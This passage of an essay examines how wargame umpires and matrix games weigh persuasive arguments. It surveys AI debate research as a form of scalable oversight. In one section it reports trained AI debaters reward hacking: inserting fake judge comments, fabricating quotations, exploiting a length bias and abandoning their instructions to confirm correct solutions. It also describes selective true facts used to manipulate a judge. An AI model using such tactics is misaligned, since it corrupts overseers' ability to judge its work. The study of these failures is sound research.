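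Repetition also doesn't protect against an error that all the rulings share, such as a wrong missile figure in the Taiwan games or a consistent bias in a single AI umpire. League and Dawson compare running one AI system a thousand times to weighing a steak with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a very precise but wrong answer. They recommend comparing the system with something outside it, such as other AI systems, human play or mathematical solutions.

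### What human umpires might change

It is hard to guess whether human umpires would contradict themselves as often as Epstein's AI umpires did. A free umpire at the Naval War College knows the whole state of the game, which might make their rulings more consistent, whereas the AI umpires were given only the scenario, the move, the team's resources and their own earlier rulings. But two human umpires with different careers might differ much more than Opus and Gemini did, since AI systems from different companies may have been trained on much of the same text.

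Measuring how much a human umpire's rulings vary on the same moves would be awkward, because people remember what they decided. An organiser could wait several months before asking again, or mix the old moves in with new ones. Downes-Martin's proposal to study umpires as closely as players would give a practical reason to try, since an umpire who reverses one ruling in six on a second reading has an important influence on the game.

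Epstein plans a smaller test in which two wargamers will rule on 40 of the moves without seeing the AI rulings. If they differ from the published rules about as often as the free AI umpires did, only about five outcomes will change, which is too few to distinguish one method from another. Comparing the odds they assign would be more informative than counting changed outcomes. The test can show only whether the AI umpires rule as experienced wargamers would. Epstein describes it as the only test of which rulings are right, but there are no known correct rulings to check the wargamers against either.

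Ideally, someone other than Epstein would run the larger version. He founded the Long Game Project, the consultancy that produced the game, and acknowledges that it could profit if more people adopted these methods. He offers the rulings and analysis scripts on request but has not released the software that runs the game. Another team could still apply his design to its own records if its umpires had written down the odds and dice rolls for every move. Mitchard and Ng already advise umpires to keep careful records so that analysts can reconstruct a game and investigate the branches that were not played.

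## Whether matrix games reward persuasion over soundness

In a matrix game the players supply the reasons that set the odds, so a team that argues well might get better odds than its plan deserves. This worry rests on three claims:

1. A move's chance of success depends on which reasons the assessors accept. (The assessors are whoever sets the odds: the umpire, a panel or everyone holding a card.)
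2. Assessors accept a reason partly because the speaker is fluent, confident or senior, or because the idea is familiar. None of this is evidence that the move would work.
3. Players who want to win choose moves they can defend well.

If all three are true, too many moves in matrix games will succeed merely because they are easy to argue for, and a sponsor who studies the winning plans may learn the wrong lessons.

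### How far arguments set the odds

George Mason University's *Game Instructions* describes a matrix game about Kaliningrad and the Baltic region, in which students play five teams, including Russia, NATO and the United States. According to the instructions, students' effectiveness depends largely on four things, including the ability to deliver "substantive and clearly articulated arguments". Each move starts with the usual 58 per cent chance of success on two dice, and the umpire adds or subtracts points for the strength of the arguments and the difficulty of the action.

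The instructions include a script for a sample round of a similar game about the South China Sea, in which the umpire explains each modifier.

| Move | Umpire's grounds | Roll needed | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia hosts a regional security conference | Persuasive arguments | 6 or more | 72% |
| The Philippines seeks investors for oil and gas exploration | Substantive and persuasive arguments | 5 or more | 83% |
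| Vietnam and Malaysia hold a naval exercise | Convincing arguments, but two small navies new to working together | 7 or more | 58% |
| Malaysia sends its navy to protect fishing rights | Navy already busy with the exercise | 11 or more | 8% |
| The United States tries to rejoin a trade pact | Opposition at home | 8 or more | 42% |
| China declares an air defence zone | Strong forces and a successful earlier exercise | 5 or more | 83% |

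Persuasive arguments improved the odds for Indonesia and the Philippines. But the umpire gave the naval exercise no bonus, despite calling the case for it convincing, because of who would carry it out. The largest modifier in the round, minus four for Malaysia's overstretched navy, came from a fact no player had raised in debating the move. The American move lost a point even though four of the five other teams said it would work. The script is a demonstration, so it shows how its writers want umpires to rule, and a tired umpire in a real game may be less careful.

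The Philippine move is less reassuring. It invited American and Chinese companies to explore around Scarborough Shoal, which China also claims. Most of the arguments were about who had the right to drill there. The American player said American companies were interested, but nobody asked whether a company would send a drilling ship where Chinese patrol boats might turn it away. After a roll of 12, the umpire ruled that Chinese companies had joined in, although China's own player had opposed the move. The legal arguments may have been good, but they were weak evidence of what investors would do.

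Opponents are supposed to catch this kind of mistake and have a motive to look for it. China's player could have mentioned the patrol boats but restated China's legal claim instead. The other teams had their own interests too. Vietnam and Malaysia both supported the Philippine move, and George Mason University encourages its students to build coalitions whose members argue for each other's actions. Support from other governments is good evidence for Indonesia's conference, which needs guests who want it to succeed, but much weaker evidence about an oil field.

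The umpire can also reject bad reasons. In Professional Wargaming's *Kazhdyy Gorod*, an introductory matrix game about unrest in an invented city, a police chief wants to disperse protesters in an industrial district and gives four reasons why he can. His opponents reply that factory walls would keep out the police vehicles and that the protesters could fight with pipes and lumps of concrete. The umpire thinks the protesters would be outside the walls and could find things to fight with anywhere, so he counts the two objections as one. This raises the chief's chance of success from 83 to 92 per cent. The umpire is trying to judge soundness, but he can rely only on his own idea of how protesters behave.

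When players give hardly any reasons for their actions, those reasons matter less because the umpire has to rely on personal judgment, much as in free adjudication. Balagan reports that two people who played a scenario about a missing general often wrote down only the action they wanted. The reasons they did give did not always come from the briefing or from earlier events in the game.

### Confidence, rank and talking time

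Dstl, which often uses matrix games, reports that they reward clear expression and confident argument in front of a group, and that the most senior or most expert person in the room can often push out other views. Professional Wargaming's *Matrix Game SWOT Analysis* (2016) lists the need for "facility with language" as a weakness that may disadvantage players in multinational games. If an Estonian officer and a British officer give the same reason for a plan and the umpire accepts only the one in better English, the same plan gets different odds. These are practitioners' observations, and neither source measures the size of the effect.

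Psychologists have measured something similar in other groups. Anderson and Kilduff (2009), in *Why do dominant personalities attain influence in face-to-face groups?*, studied how people with dominant personalities come to seem competent. According to JobsInTheMoney (2009), a careers blog, they gave 17 teams of four students 45 minutes to design an imaginary environmental charity or commercial website, with a $400 prize for the best team. The students then rated their teammates, and gave the most dominant members the highest ratings for qualities such as general intelligence and self-discipline.

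That experiment could not rule out that the dominant students really were more able, so a second one used problems with right answers. According to dvm360's article on the research, *Speak up-or forever fall behind*, the teams solved problems from old standardised tests, and observers picked the most outspoken members as the most competent even when their answers were wrong. In figures from Anderson quoted in Management-Issues' *Survival of the loudest*, the most dominant quarter of the students gave answers 63 per cent of the time and the least dominant quarter 36 per cent, although the two groups were equally competent.

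A matrix game removes part of this advantage because teams speak in a fixed order, so a player cannot gain influence over the assessors by speaking more often. George Mason University also has a different student speak for each team every round, and Mouat tells umpires to stop people who interrupt. But a dominant player can still decide which move the team proposes, and a confident manner may also help in the one speech each team gets.

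Being right also gives people influence. *Action-based confidence sharing and collective decision making* compared people's private answers with the answer their group agreed on. Correct answers were more likely to become the group's answer, and so were answers people were more confident of. Confidence mattered less in larger groups, and the decline was greatest for wrong answers. If this carries over to wargames, it is a reason to have everyone in the room, rather than a panel of two or three, assess a move.

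The kind of question probably matters too. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* discusses the confidence heuristic, the habit of treating confidence as a sign of knowledge. According to the paper, when a problem has a demonstrable solution, someone who knows the answer can sometimes convince others by argument without seeming confident. Confidence should have the most influence on matters of judgment, where good arguments are harder to put into words. Matrix games mostly deal with matters of judgment, such as whether a neutral government will open a port.

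Confidence is still some evidence that a speaker is right. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* cites research in which two people did better than one when they shared their confidence accurately. A submariner who is sure about sonar and hesitant about mines is giving the assessors useful information. Rank is also some evidence, since an admiral has usually seen more operations than a lieutenant. These signals mislead when a speaker sounds equally sure about everything, or when the admiral's experience comes from ships long out of service.

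Expert assessors may be harder to fool, at least in their own field. The umpire in the South China Sea script knew enough about small navies to give the joint exercise no bonus. But one matrix-game move can involve sonar, gas contracts and an election. In *Wargame players don't know that they don't know*, Downes-Martin (2019) advises analysts to qualify players' claims about a subject according to their credible expertise in it. For claims about how two subjects interact, he advises analysts to consider the players' expertise in both, because a game is too short for specialists to teach each other their fields. A submariner and a diplomat might each notice a bad argument in their own field but both miss one about how sinking a tanker would affect the neutral country's election.

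### Sealed estimates after a shared speech

The estimate cards that Mouat prefers keep a lieutenant from copying an admiral's number, but if the admiral made the main speech, the lieutenant has already heard the admiral's opinion.

To see how much this matters, suppose each person's estimate has two independent errors, each with a typical size (standard deviation) of 15 percentage points. One is private and comes from that person's own experience, and the other is shared because everyone heard the same misleading speech. If n people estimate separately and the umpire takes the mean, the typical error is √(15² + 15²/n) percentage points.

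| People estimating | Typical error with the shared speech | Typical error from private mistakes alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 points | 15 points |
| 5 | 16 points | 7 points |
| 50 | 15 points | 2 points |

Averaging the estimates of a large group cancels most individual errors but not the effect of the speech they all heard, so fifty listeners do hardly better than five. Taking the median would not help, because the speech shifts the estimate on every card in the same direction.

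Sealed estimates are still useful if people would otherwise copy one another. Mouat also wants to keep discussion short, and cites a conjecture by the researcher Harri Oinas-Kukkonen that too much communication makes a group less intelligent. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* offers little support for this conjecture. Its experiment compared people working in isolation, with passive communication and with active communication. Accuracy was 3.3 points higher with passive communication than in isolation and 3.1 points higher with active communication, and the 0.2-point difference between the two could easily be chance. Active communication did lower people's confidence by about 5 points compared with passive communication.

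Those people worked in pairs, though, and neither partner had a reason to mislead the other. A matrix game may put a dozen people in a room, on two teams that want opposite answers, so a loud participant is presumably a greater danger there.

An organiser could measure how much a speech changed the estimates by collecting cards twice, once after a team announces its move and again after the arguments. If the estimates jumped from 50 to 80 per cent, analysts could check that speech first. The jump would not prove that the speech was misleading, because it may have contained a fact that nobody else knew.

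### Choosing moves that are easy to defend

Even assessors who are right on average can overestimate the chances of the moves that players choose. For example, Blue might be considering four moves that each have a real 50 per cent chance of success, but that the assessors would rate at 35, 45, 55 and 65 per cent, depending on how well Blue can argue for each. If Blue always chose the move it could defend best, 65 per cent of its moves would succeed, rather than the correct 50 per cent it would get by choosing at random.

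A Blue team that sincerely chooses the plan that sounds best will make the same choice as a cynical one. The effect is larger when the assessors' mistakes vary more between moves. If they had given the four moves 48, 49, 51 and 52 per cent, Blue would gain only two points by choosing the move that is easiest to defend.

Players also have other reasons for choosing a move. George Mason University gives every student national goals, and an easily defended press release may do little to advance them. Burns and colleagues report a remark at the 2022 forum that players in Cold War games seemed not to want their peers to think of them as warmongers. Those were not matrix games, but players in matrix games might avoid a move that is awkward to defend for the same reason, whatever its chance of success.

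Recordings of real matrix games exist, but they have not yet settled whether the games reward persuasion over soundness. For *Polimatrix*, Gledhill, Zhu and Zwarts recorded nine sessions of a game about the early stages of Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine. One side played Russia and the other Ukraine, for three rounds. Low-risk moves, such as a field attack, could succeed without discussion. High-risk moves, such as an international loan, needed a majority of the adjudicators' votes after a debate. In two sessions the game master was the only adjudicator.

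Gledhill and colleagues then compared the language of novice and experienced players, in transcripts totalling about 104,000 words. Novices spoke directly and mostly about the game in front of them, with phrases such as "do you want to negotiate?" Experienced players were more indirect and talked more about wider strategy. Novices typically said "I don't know" when they did not understand something, while experienced players often used it to introduce a suggestion. The cause of these differences is unclear, because all the novice sessions took place face to face and all the experienced ones online, and most of the novices were playing in a second language.

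Gledhill and colleagues do not report whether any way of speaking won more votes or points. They rely on earlier research that links successful negotiation to habits such as coordinated turn-taking and a focus on alternatives. They want language to count when people evaluate how well a game went, whereas the worry about matrix games is that persuasion counts too much. Players would study 10 to 20 utterances from their own session and ask whether rhetorical skill and fluency had contributed to success, though Gledhill and colleagues have not yet tried this with players. The exercise is reasonable for trainee negotiators but would be a poor way to judge a plan for getting tankers through a strait.

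Dice limit what a persuasive team can gain. If a speech raises a move's chance of success from a realistic 50 per cent to 83, the move will succeed, on average, 33 more times in 100 attempts than it should. If the same speech won a majority vote every time and there were no dice, the move would succeed 50 more times than it should. But rolling dice does not favour sound plans over unsound ones, because both fail equally often when given an 83 per cent chance. Epstein's results suggested that counting reasons can itself raise the odds, and any such rise would add to the excess from persuasion.

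### Winning over an ally and sinking a ship

Whether rewarding persuasion is a fault depends partly on the move. If Red's player argues that a submarine will sink a tanker, the odds should depend on the range, the sonar conditions and the escorts, and any extra chance Red gets for eloquence is an error. But if Blue asks an ally to lend it two escorts, someone has to persuade the ally's government, so skill at persuasion is one of the things the game is supposed to represent.

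It matters who has to be persuaded. When another player represents the ally, Mouat advises Blue simply to ask that player. Professional Wargaming calls it "essentially pointless" to argue that a character played by someone else has changed their mind when the two players can make a deal privately. Under a similar George Mason University rule for conferences and joint exercises, the umpire first asks each invited team whether it will take part.

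Real negotiation between players is a better model of diplomacy than a speech to an umpire, but how realistic it is depends on who is playing. Mouat recommends typecasting and would not ask a quiet introvert to play Vladimir Putin. Even a well-cast player may lend the escorts just to keep the game moving or because a friend asked, whereas a real minister would have to defend the decision to parliament. Professional Wargaming therefore recommends that organisers of analytical games record what each side offered and why they did or did not agree, including the reasons they kept private.

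When nobody plays the ally, Blue has to convince the umpire that the ally's government would agree, which is different from convincing the government itself. An appeal to old military friendship might impress a room of officers but make no difference to a cabinet worried about gas prices. Blue's eloquence is useful evidence of what the ally would do only if the umpire responds much as that cabinet would and Blue's real diplomats are about as persuasive as the player.

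The same difficulty arises with the protest leader in *Kazhdyy Gorod*. A player can argue that the leader's impassioned speech has inspired the crowd, which deserves a bonus against the police. An umpire should consider how well the leader speaks and what the crowd wants to hear. A shy player who describes the speech in one flat sentence should get the same bonus as one who acts it out.

Many moves combine a physical task with a political one, and the umpire can roll for each separately. In the South China Sea script, China's air defence zone would require foreign aircraft to announce themselves before entering. The umpire gave China an 83 per cent chance of being able to enforce the zone, because of its radars, aircraft and earlier exercise, and an 8 per cent chance of getting other countries to accept it. China succeeded on the first roll and failed on the second, so the zone came into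 force and tensions rose. A single roll for the whole move would have let a good argument about radar raise the chance of diplomatic acceptance too.

### If the aim is to collect reasons

A defender of matrix games could accept much of this criticism and reply that nobody should use the games to predict which plans will work. Mouat says their purpose is to create a credible narrative that gives players insight, and Sepinsky takes a similar view of wargames in general. Dstl finds matrix games useful for defining a problem, identifying the factors involved and drawing out expert judgment, all of which analysts can then examine further. In a class like George Mason University's, learning to argue clearly is also one of the aims.

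This is a good reply when analysts record the reasons and check them later. An analyst who read the South China Sea script could notice that nobody had considered the patrol boats, and ask an oil company about them. The success of the Philippine move would then matter little.

Rulings affect which reasons people give later in the game. For example, if a neutral port opens to Blue because of a weak argument, Blue spends the next three turns planning a landing with plenty of fuel. Nobody explains how Blue would manage with less, so the analysts never collect those reasons. Dstl warns that a matrix game can continue on false assumptions in this way.

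A preference for confident speakers can distort the list of reasons analysts work from, as well as the odds. Dstl finds that matrix games can be daunting for people who are new or less confident, and analysts can't record a reason that nobody says aloud. Dstl also finds that the games tend to concentrate on subjects the players know well. *Making better decisions in groups*, a review of research, reports that a group may ignore a woman's opinion until a man repeats it. An analyst who later reads only the accepted reasons may credit the idea to the wrong person, or miss it if nobody repeated it.

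### What nobody has measured

The published rules leave little doubt that arguments change the odds, and the group experiments make it likely that confident speakers get more credit than their knowledge deserves. There is much less evidence that players choose moves because they are easy to defend. Nobody appears to have measured how much a speaker's delivery changes the odds in a matrix game, or whether winning plans are less sound than losing ones. Mouat lists the shortage of academic research among the method's drawbacks, though he thinks the situation is improving.

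A fairly simple experiment could test the effect of delivery. An actor would present the same move to different groups of assessors, fluently to some and haltingly to others, giving true reasons in half of the presentations and false ones in the rest. If fluency raised the average estimate by 15 points and true reasons raised it by only 5, the worry that matrix games reward persuasion over soundness would be justified for that kind of move.

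The experimenter would need to know which reasons were false. In *Expressing Uncertainty*, a 2025 wargaming conference talk, Jones suggests comparing a team's decisions with the information the organisers gave it. If the harbour is six metres deep in the briefing, an argument that relies on deep water is false within the game, and an analyst can see whether the assessors noticed. This would test whether a reason is true, but not whether it justifies an 80 per cent chance of success.

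Testing how players choose their moves would require records made before anyone speaks. Each team could privately rate every move it considered, once for its real chance of success and once for how easy it would be to argue for. If the second rating predicted the team's choice better than the first, players would be choosing moves more because they are easy to argue for than because they are likely to work.

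## What AI debate experiments show about persuasive argument

AI safety researchers have run many of the experiments on argument that wargamers have not. They study AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. When the correct answer is known, the researchers can count how often the arguments lead the judge towards or away from it.

### The 2018 proposal

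*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems whose work people cannot check for themselves. People often train an AI system by rating its answers, but this fails when an answer has a flaw too subtle for the rater to notice. A second AI system might notice the flaw, and it has a reason to point it out if doing so helps it win the debate.

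Both systems see a question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum. Training repeats the debate many times and reinforces whatever wins. Afterwards, the system can answer questions without a debate.

In the paper's example, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge now only has to decide whether the passport can arrive in time, rather than compare everything about the two places.

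In mathematics this can work exactly. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below a million, and the judge can only add numbers and test whether a single number is prime. Alice must also say how many primes lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, says which. She then splits that half and gives a count for each part. After 20 splits they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. With perfect play, such a judge can settle any problem in a very large class called PSPACE, but without an opponent the judge can only handle the class NP, where a correct answer comes with a proof that is quick to check.

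The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as a hypothesis. Their first experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two AI debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing single pixels to an AI judge. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge was right 59.4 per cent of the time when it saw six random pixels, and 88.9 per cent of the time when the debaters chose the six. In these debates, the liar had to name its false digit in advance. When it could change its answer during the debate, the honest debater won only 74.4 per cent of the time.

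*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warned that in some debates a compelling lie may beat the correct answer. Irving and colleagues also worried about belief bias, people's tendency to accept an argument because they already agree with its conclusion.

### How a debate differs from a matrix game

| | AI debate as proposed in 2018 | Matrix game |
|---|---|---|
| Sides | Two, and one wins only if the other loses | Usually several, and some may gain from the same move |
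| Judge | A person who knows less than the debaters | The umpire, a panel or everyone present, who may know more than the speaker |
| Right answer | Known in most experiments, but not in many intended uses | Hardly ever known |
| Chance | None, because the judge picks the winner | The assessors set the odds, and dice usually decide |
| Training to win | Many rounds that reward only winning | Little or none, and players often have other aims |
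| One refuted reason | Can lose the debate | Costs the team a point |
| Effect of winning | Ends the debate | Makes the move a fact in later turns |

The rule about refuted reasons would change how players argue. Suppose Blue gives four reasons why its convoy will get through, and Red proves one of them false. In a matrix game, the umpire would strike out that reason and Blue would keep the other three. Under the 2018 rules, Blue could lose the whole debate, so adding weak reasons would be risky. Irving and colleagues recognise that this is too harsh for a case built from several pieces of weak evidence. They suggest debaters state their confidence in each point, so an opponent can attack a weak point only if the speaker has overstated it.

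Debate also works badly when outcomes depend on chance, as they do in most wargames. A dishonest debater can describe a chain of events in which each step is plausible but the whole is very unlikely. A judge who checks the steps one by one may find nothing to object to. Matrix games that allow only one action per turn limit this problem because each event needs its own roll.

### Experiments with an answer key

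The first results were mixed. In 2022, one- and two-turn debates did not significantly help people answer hard questions about a text. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues let debaters quote from a text that the judge could not read, and judges did better than with a single adviser. They also dropped the 2018 rule that a judge must vote against any debater caught lying. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises two studies from 2024. Akbir Khan's team found that debates between strong AI systems helped weaker judges who could not see the text, and helped more when the debaters were more persuasive. Zachary Kenton's team found that debate had no consistent advantage over judges answering alone when the debaters had no information hidden from the judge.

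Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 judges who already had opinions about COVID-19, half mainstream and half sceptical, and asked them whether factual claims about the disease were true. Each judge questioned either two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or one copy arguing for a randomly chosen side. The AI systems could cite reference sources. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent over 448 debates and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent over 448 sessions with a single adviser.

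A single adviser with no opponent often changed the judge's answer, even when the adviser was wrong. Judges who started with the wrong answer switched 75 per cent of the time when a correct adviser contradicted them, and judges who started with the right answer switched 51 per cent of the time when a mistaken adviser did. A move in a matrix game has the same advantage when no other team objects.

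Debate helped both groups of judges. Its advantage over the single adviser was 15.2 points for judges with mainstream views, but only 4.7 points for sceptical judges, a difference that could be due to chance.

The 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues used less familiar topics, such as the history of supersonic airliners, and involved 507 people under five conditions. About half the judges started with a false general belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, in three turns of up to 100 words each and without any hidden source. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A single adviser made no significant difference (51.3 per cent before and 48.8 after). Debate corrected many mistakes, but judges were still wrong about two times in five.

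Some judges also discussed the debate in small groups, which did not improve their accuracy: it was 63 per cent before the discussion and 62 after it. When the researchers combined each group's separate votes and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 after it. The gap between voting and discussion is small, but the result supports Mouat's practice of collecting estimates separately.

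AI judges gained less reliably. The next table gives results for judges to which the researchers had not assigned any beliefs.

| AI judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | No |
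| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Most of these systems probably had the relevant facts already, so debate gave them little new information. Gemma, a small model, was right nearly three-quarters of the time without the arguments, but did no better than guessing with them. An organiser who wants an AI system to judge arguments in a wargame should therefore first test whether arguments make it less accurate, as well as checking for the inconsistency that Epstein found in AI umpires.

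The same study put AI judges on panels after giving some of them false beliefs. On panels of seven copies of one system, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer 16.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8.6 per cent for judges in a mistaken minority. On panels of different systems, judges in a mistaken minority gave up their answer more often, at 27.8 per cent compared with 11.1 per cent for those in a correct minority. The mixed panels also had more varied assigned personalities, which may explain part of the difference. These results are some reason to choose wargame assessors with different careers.

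### A critic who knows more, and a judge who checks

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether debate could supply better rewards for training. If a judge marks a wrong answer as right, the AI system being trained learns to repeat the mistake. In their experiment, one AI system attempted a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker AI judge decided whether it was correct. They scored the judge using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

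Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debater and judge, compared with hearing only the system that had solved the problem. It made no significant difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. The judges in those two pairings also checked less for themselves when a critic took part. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, one judge had worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 per cent without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. Five pairings are too few to show whether the critic's ability or the judge's reduced checking matters more.

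An umpire could make the same mistake when a retired submariner objects to a plan. The objection helps if the submariner knows something the umpire doesn't and the umpire then checks the chart. If the umpire just defers to the submariner's experience, the ruling can only be as good as the submariner's opinion.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals hardly changed the verdicts. So in a matrix game, one short objection from a well-informed opponent may be worth more than a long exchange. Elasky and colleagues also note that in earlier experiments debate helped less when the judge could read the text too, so some of the gain must have come from the evidence debaters supplied rather than from the contest between them.

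*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight (2026)* describes a method in which AI advisers cooperate to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that the judge can check. The method raised judges' accuracy by 12.9 per cent on average.

### What training to win teaches

The AI systems in those experiments had no special training in winning debates. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one AI system to play both sides of a debate about difficult mathematics problems. As Alice, it solved a problem, and as Bob, it argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker AI judge voted eight times. Alice's reward was the share of votes she won, and Bob received the rest. The researchers knew the correct answers but did not use them in training.

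They also trained Alice without Bob, and she learned to fool the judge. She began adding fake comments from the judge to her solutions, and less than a third of the way through training about 90 per cent of the solutions contained them. The judge's written checks shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Alice's reward kept rising while her answers got worse.

This did not happen when Alice had Bob as an opponent. Her accuracy reached 74.7 per cent and mostly stayed there, compared with a peak of 72.6 per cent without him. Training on the correct answers themselves produced an accuracy of 77.3 per cent.

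But Bob learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials he wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long answers. The researchers had to limit him to 150 words, which also left him less room to explain a subtle error. When they weakened the judge, Bob made up quotations from Alice's solution and put his claims in capital letters. His standard instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but late in training he rarely did, because he earned more by attacking them.

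Players who meet for one matrix game have not been trained to persuade a particular judge, but officers who argue for years before the same few umpires, with their careers partly at stake, may have had a mild form of such training. Kenton and colleagues expect debaters to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. Matrix games already have some suitable restrictions, such as a short speaking time and a limit on the number of reasons a player can give.

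### Questions with no right answer

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, used questions more like those in a wargame, because nobody could mark the answers right or wrong. Most of the questions were moral dilemmas. In one, a scientist learns that the military will probably use an invention for mass destruction and must decide whether to keep working on it. In another, a teacher sees a struggling student cheat in an exam that the student needs to pass.

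The researchers first asked four AI systems each of 300 questions five times and took each system's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a system changed its answer, which left 145. A "belief" in this study is only a position that a system takes consistently.

In the main debates, both sides wrote their arguments at the same time, in three turns of about 200 words. Each of the four systems argued both sides of every question against each of the others, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged. All four were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the 2018 claim, since someone who argues against their own belief is in a sense lying.

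In a second test, the researchers gave another AI system, GPT-5-chat, pairs of arguments that one debater had written for opposite sides of the same question. Without knowing which side the debater believed, GPT-5-chat usually rated the argument against the debater's belief as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to cite more evidence. Yet debaters won more often when arguing for the side they believed.

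Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, though they question how far this applies to AI. A simpler explanation is that the judge, Haiku, often agreed with the debaters' beliefs before it read their arguments. The four debaters shared many priorities, such as obeying the law over keeping a promise. If Haiku shared these priorities, an excellent case for breaking the law would still lose. On average, Haiku chose the same side of a question in 84.5 per cent of its verdicts, whoever was arguing. The researchers think Haiku's beliefs played a substantial part, but they did not measure them.

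If that explanation is right, the experiment is better evidence about the judge than about sincerity. In the earlier convoy example, a retired submariner who trusts escorts might reject a carefully argued plan to use decoys and accept a poor argument for escorts. An observer would then think the officer who proposed escorts was the better speaker.

The debaters' skill also affected the results. OpenAI's o3 had a win rate above 70 per cent, and because it argued both sides of every question, it cannot have won by being given better positions. It probably gained most on questions where the judge had no firm view. In a wargame, a team with an unusually good speaker could gain in the same way on the moves that assessors find hardest to judge.

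Another part of the study is relevant to the worry that players choose moves because they are easy to defend. The researchers let the systems choose a side after reading a description of a judge whose values conflicted with the systems' beliefs. The systems often switched to the side this judge would probably prefer, but they rarely switched without a description. A Blue team might similarly propose escorts because it expects an umpire who is a submariner to favor them. However, the systems had been told that their goal was to convince the judge, whereas Blue's players also want to win the war in the scenario.

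When debaters took turns instead of writing at the same time, the second speaker won significantly more often than chance in five of the six pairings. In a matrix game the objectors normally speak after the team that proposes the move, so they may have an advantage. An organiser could remove it by collecting written arguments from both sides before anyone reads them out.

### True arguments chosen for their effect

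A speaker can influence a judge without saying anything false. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Suppose the bridge is unsafe and a debater could prove it with many different facts. If the debater also wants the judge to blame poor maintenance, it can choose the facts that suggest this cause. Its opponent has no false claim to attack, and the judge still reaches the correct verdict.

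A mathematical model, not an experiment, supports the argument. One debater reports the probability of each step in a long calculation, and the other checks the reports by sampling. The first debater can hide a signal by shifting every report slightly up or down, by Δ. If Δ is less than 1/(16*d*), where *d* depends on how sensitive the calculation is to errors, the debater's chance of winning hardly changes. But over *T* steps, what the judge could learn about the hidden matter grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, until there is nothing left to reveal.

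These shifts are tiny. In the model *d* is at least 150, so Δ must be below 1/2,400, or about 0.04 of a percentage point. At that size, the formula levels off (when Δ²*T* reaches 1) only after 5.76 million steps. No matrix game has millions of steps, so we can learn little from the theorem about how much a player could convey in three speeches. The bridge example doesn't depend on the theorem, though, because whenever several true arguments would win, the speaker can choose between them for some other purpose.

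The model also measures only how much the judge could learn, and what the judge learns might be true. Holland and colleagues cite separate work by Jinwei Hu's team to show that selected facts can create false beliefs. In that work, AI systems manipulated beliefs without making directly false claims.

In a wargame, this kind of selection would do the most harm to the sponsor's conclusions. Suppose Blue's player is an escort commander who would like the navy to buy more escorts. He argues that the convoy will get through because its escorts are fast, well armed and experienced. All of this is true, and the assessors correctly give the convoy an 80 per cent chance. But its chances are good mainly because Red's submarine is short of battery power, which neither player has a motive to mention. The sponsor reads the notes and wrongly concludes that the escorts were the main reason.

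Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent challenge a pattern across many reports as well as a single report. Over 100 reports, this can detect a steady bias ten times smaller than a check on one report could, but the judge has to do more work. An analyst could similarly read all of one player's arguments together after a wargame. One speech praising escorts is unremarkable, but if the player credits escorts with every success, the analyst should look for other causes.

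Opponents can also fail to expose a false argument. Researchers call an argument obfuscated when it is so long or complicated that neither side can find the flaw, even if one side is sure that the conclusion is wrong. For example, Blue's staff might present a supply plan based on 200 estimates. Red's logistics officer knows from experience that the fuel will run out, but cannot say which estimate is wrong. In the original form of debate, Red's failure to refute the plan would count as strong evidence for it, and in a matrix game Red would have no specific reason to give against it. A newer design, prover-estimator debate, addresses this problem. According to Holland and colleagues, it lets an honest debater win with about as much computing power as a dishonest one, but only under certain assumptions about how stable the argument is.

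### Finding a fact and choosing a plan

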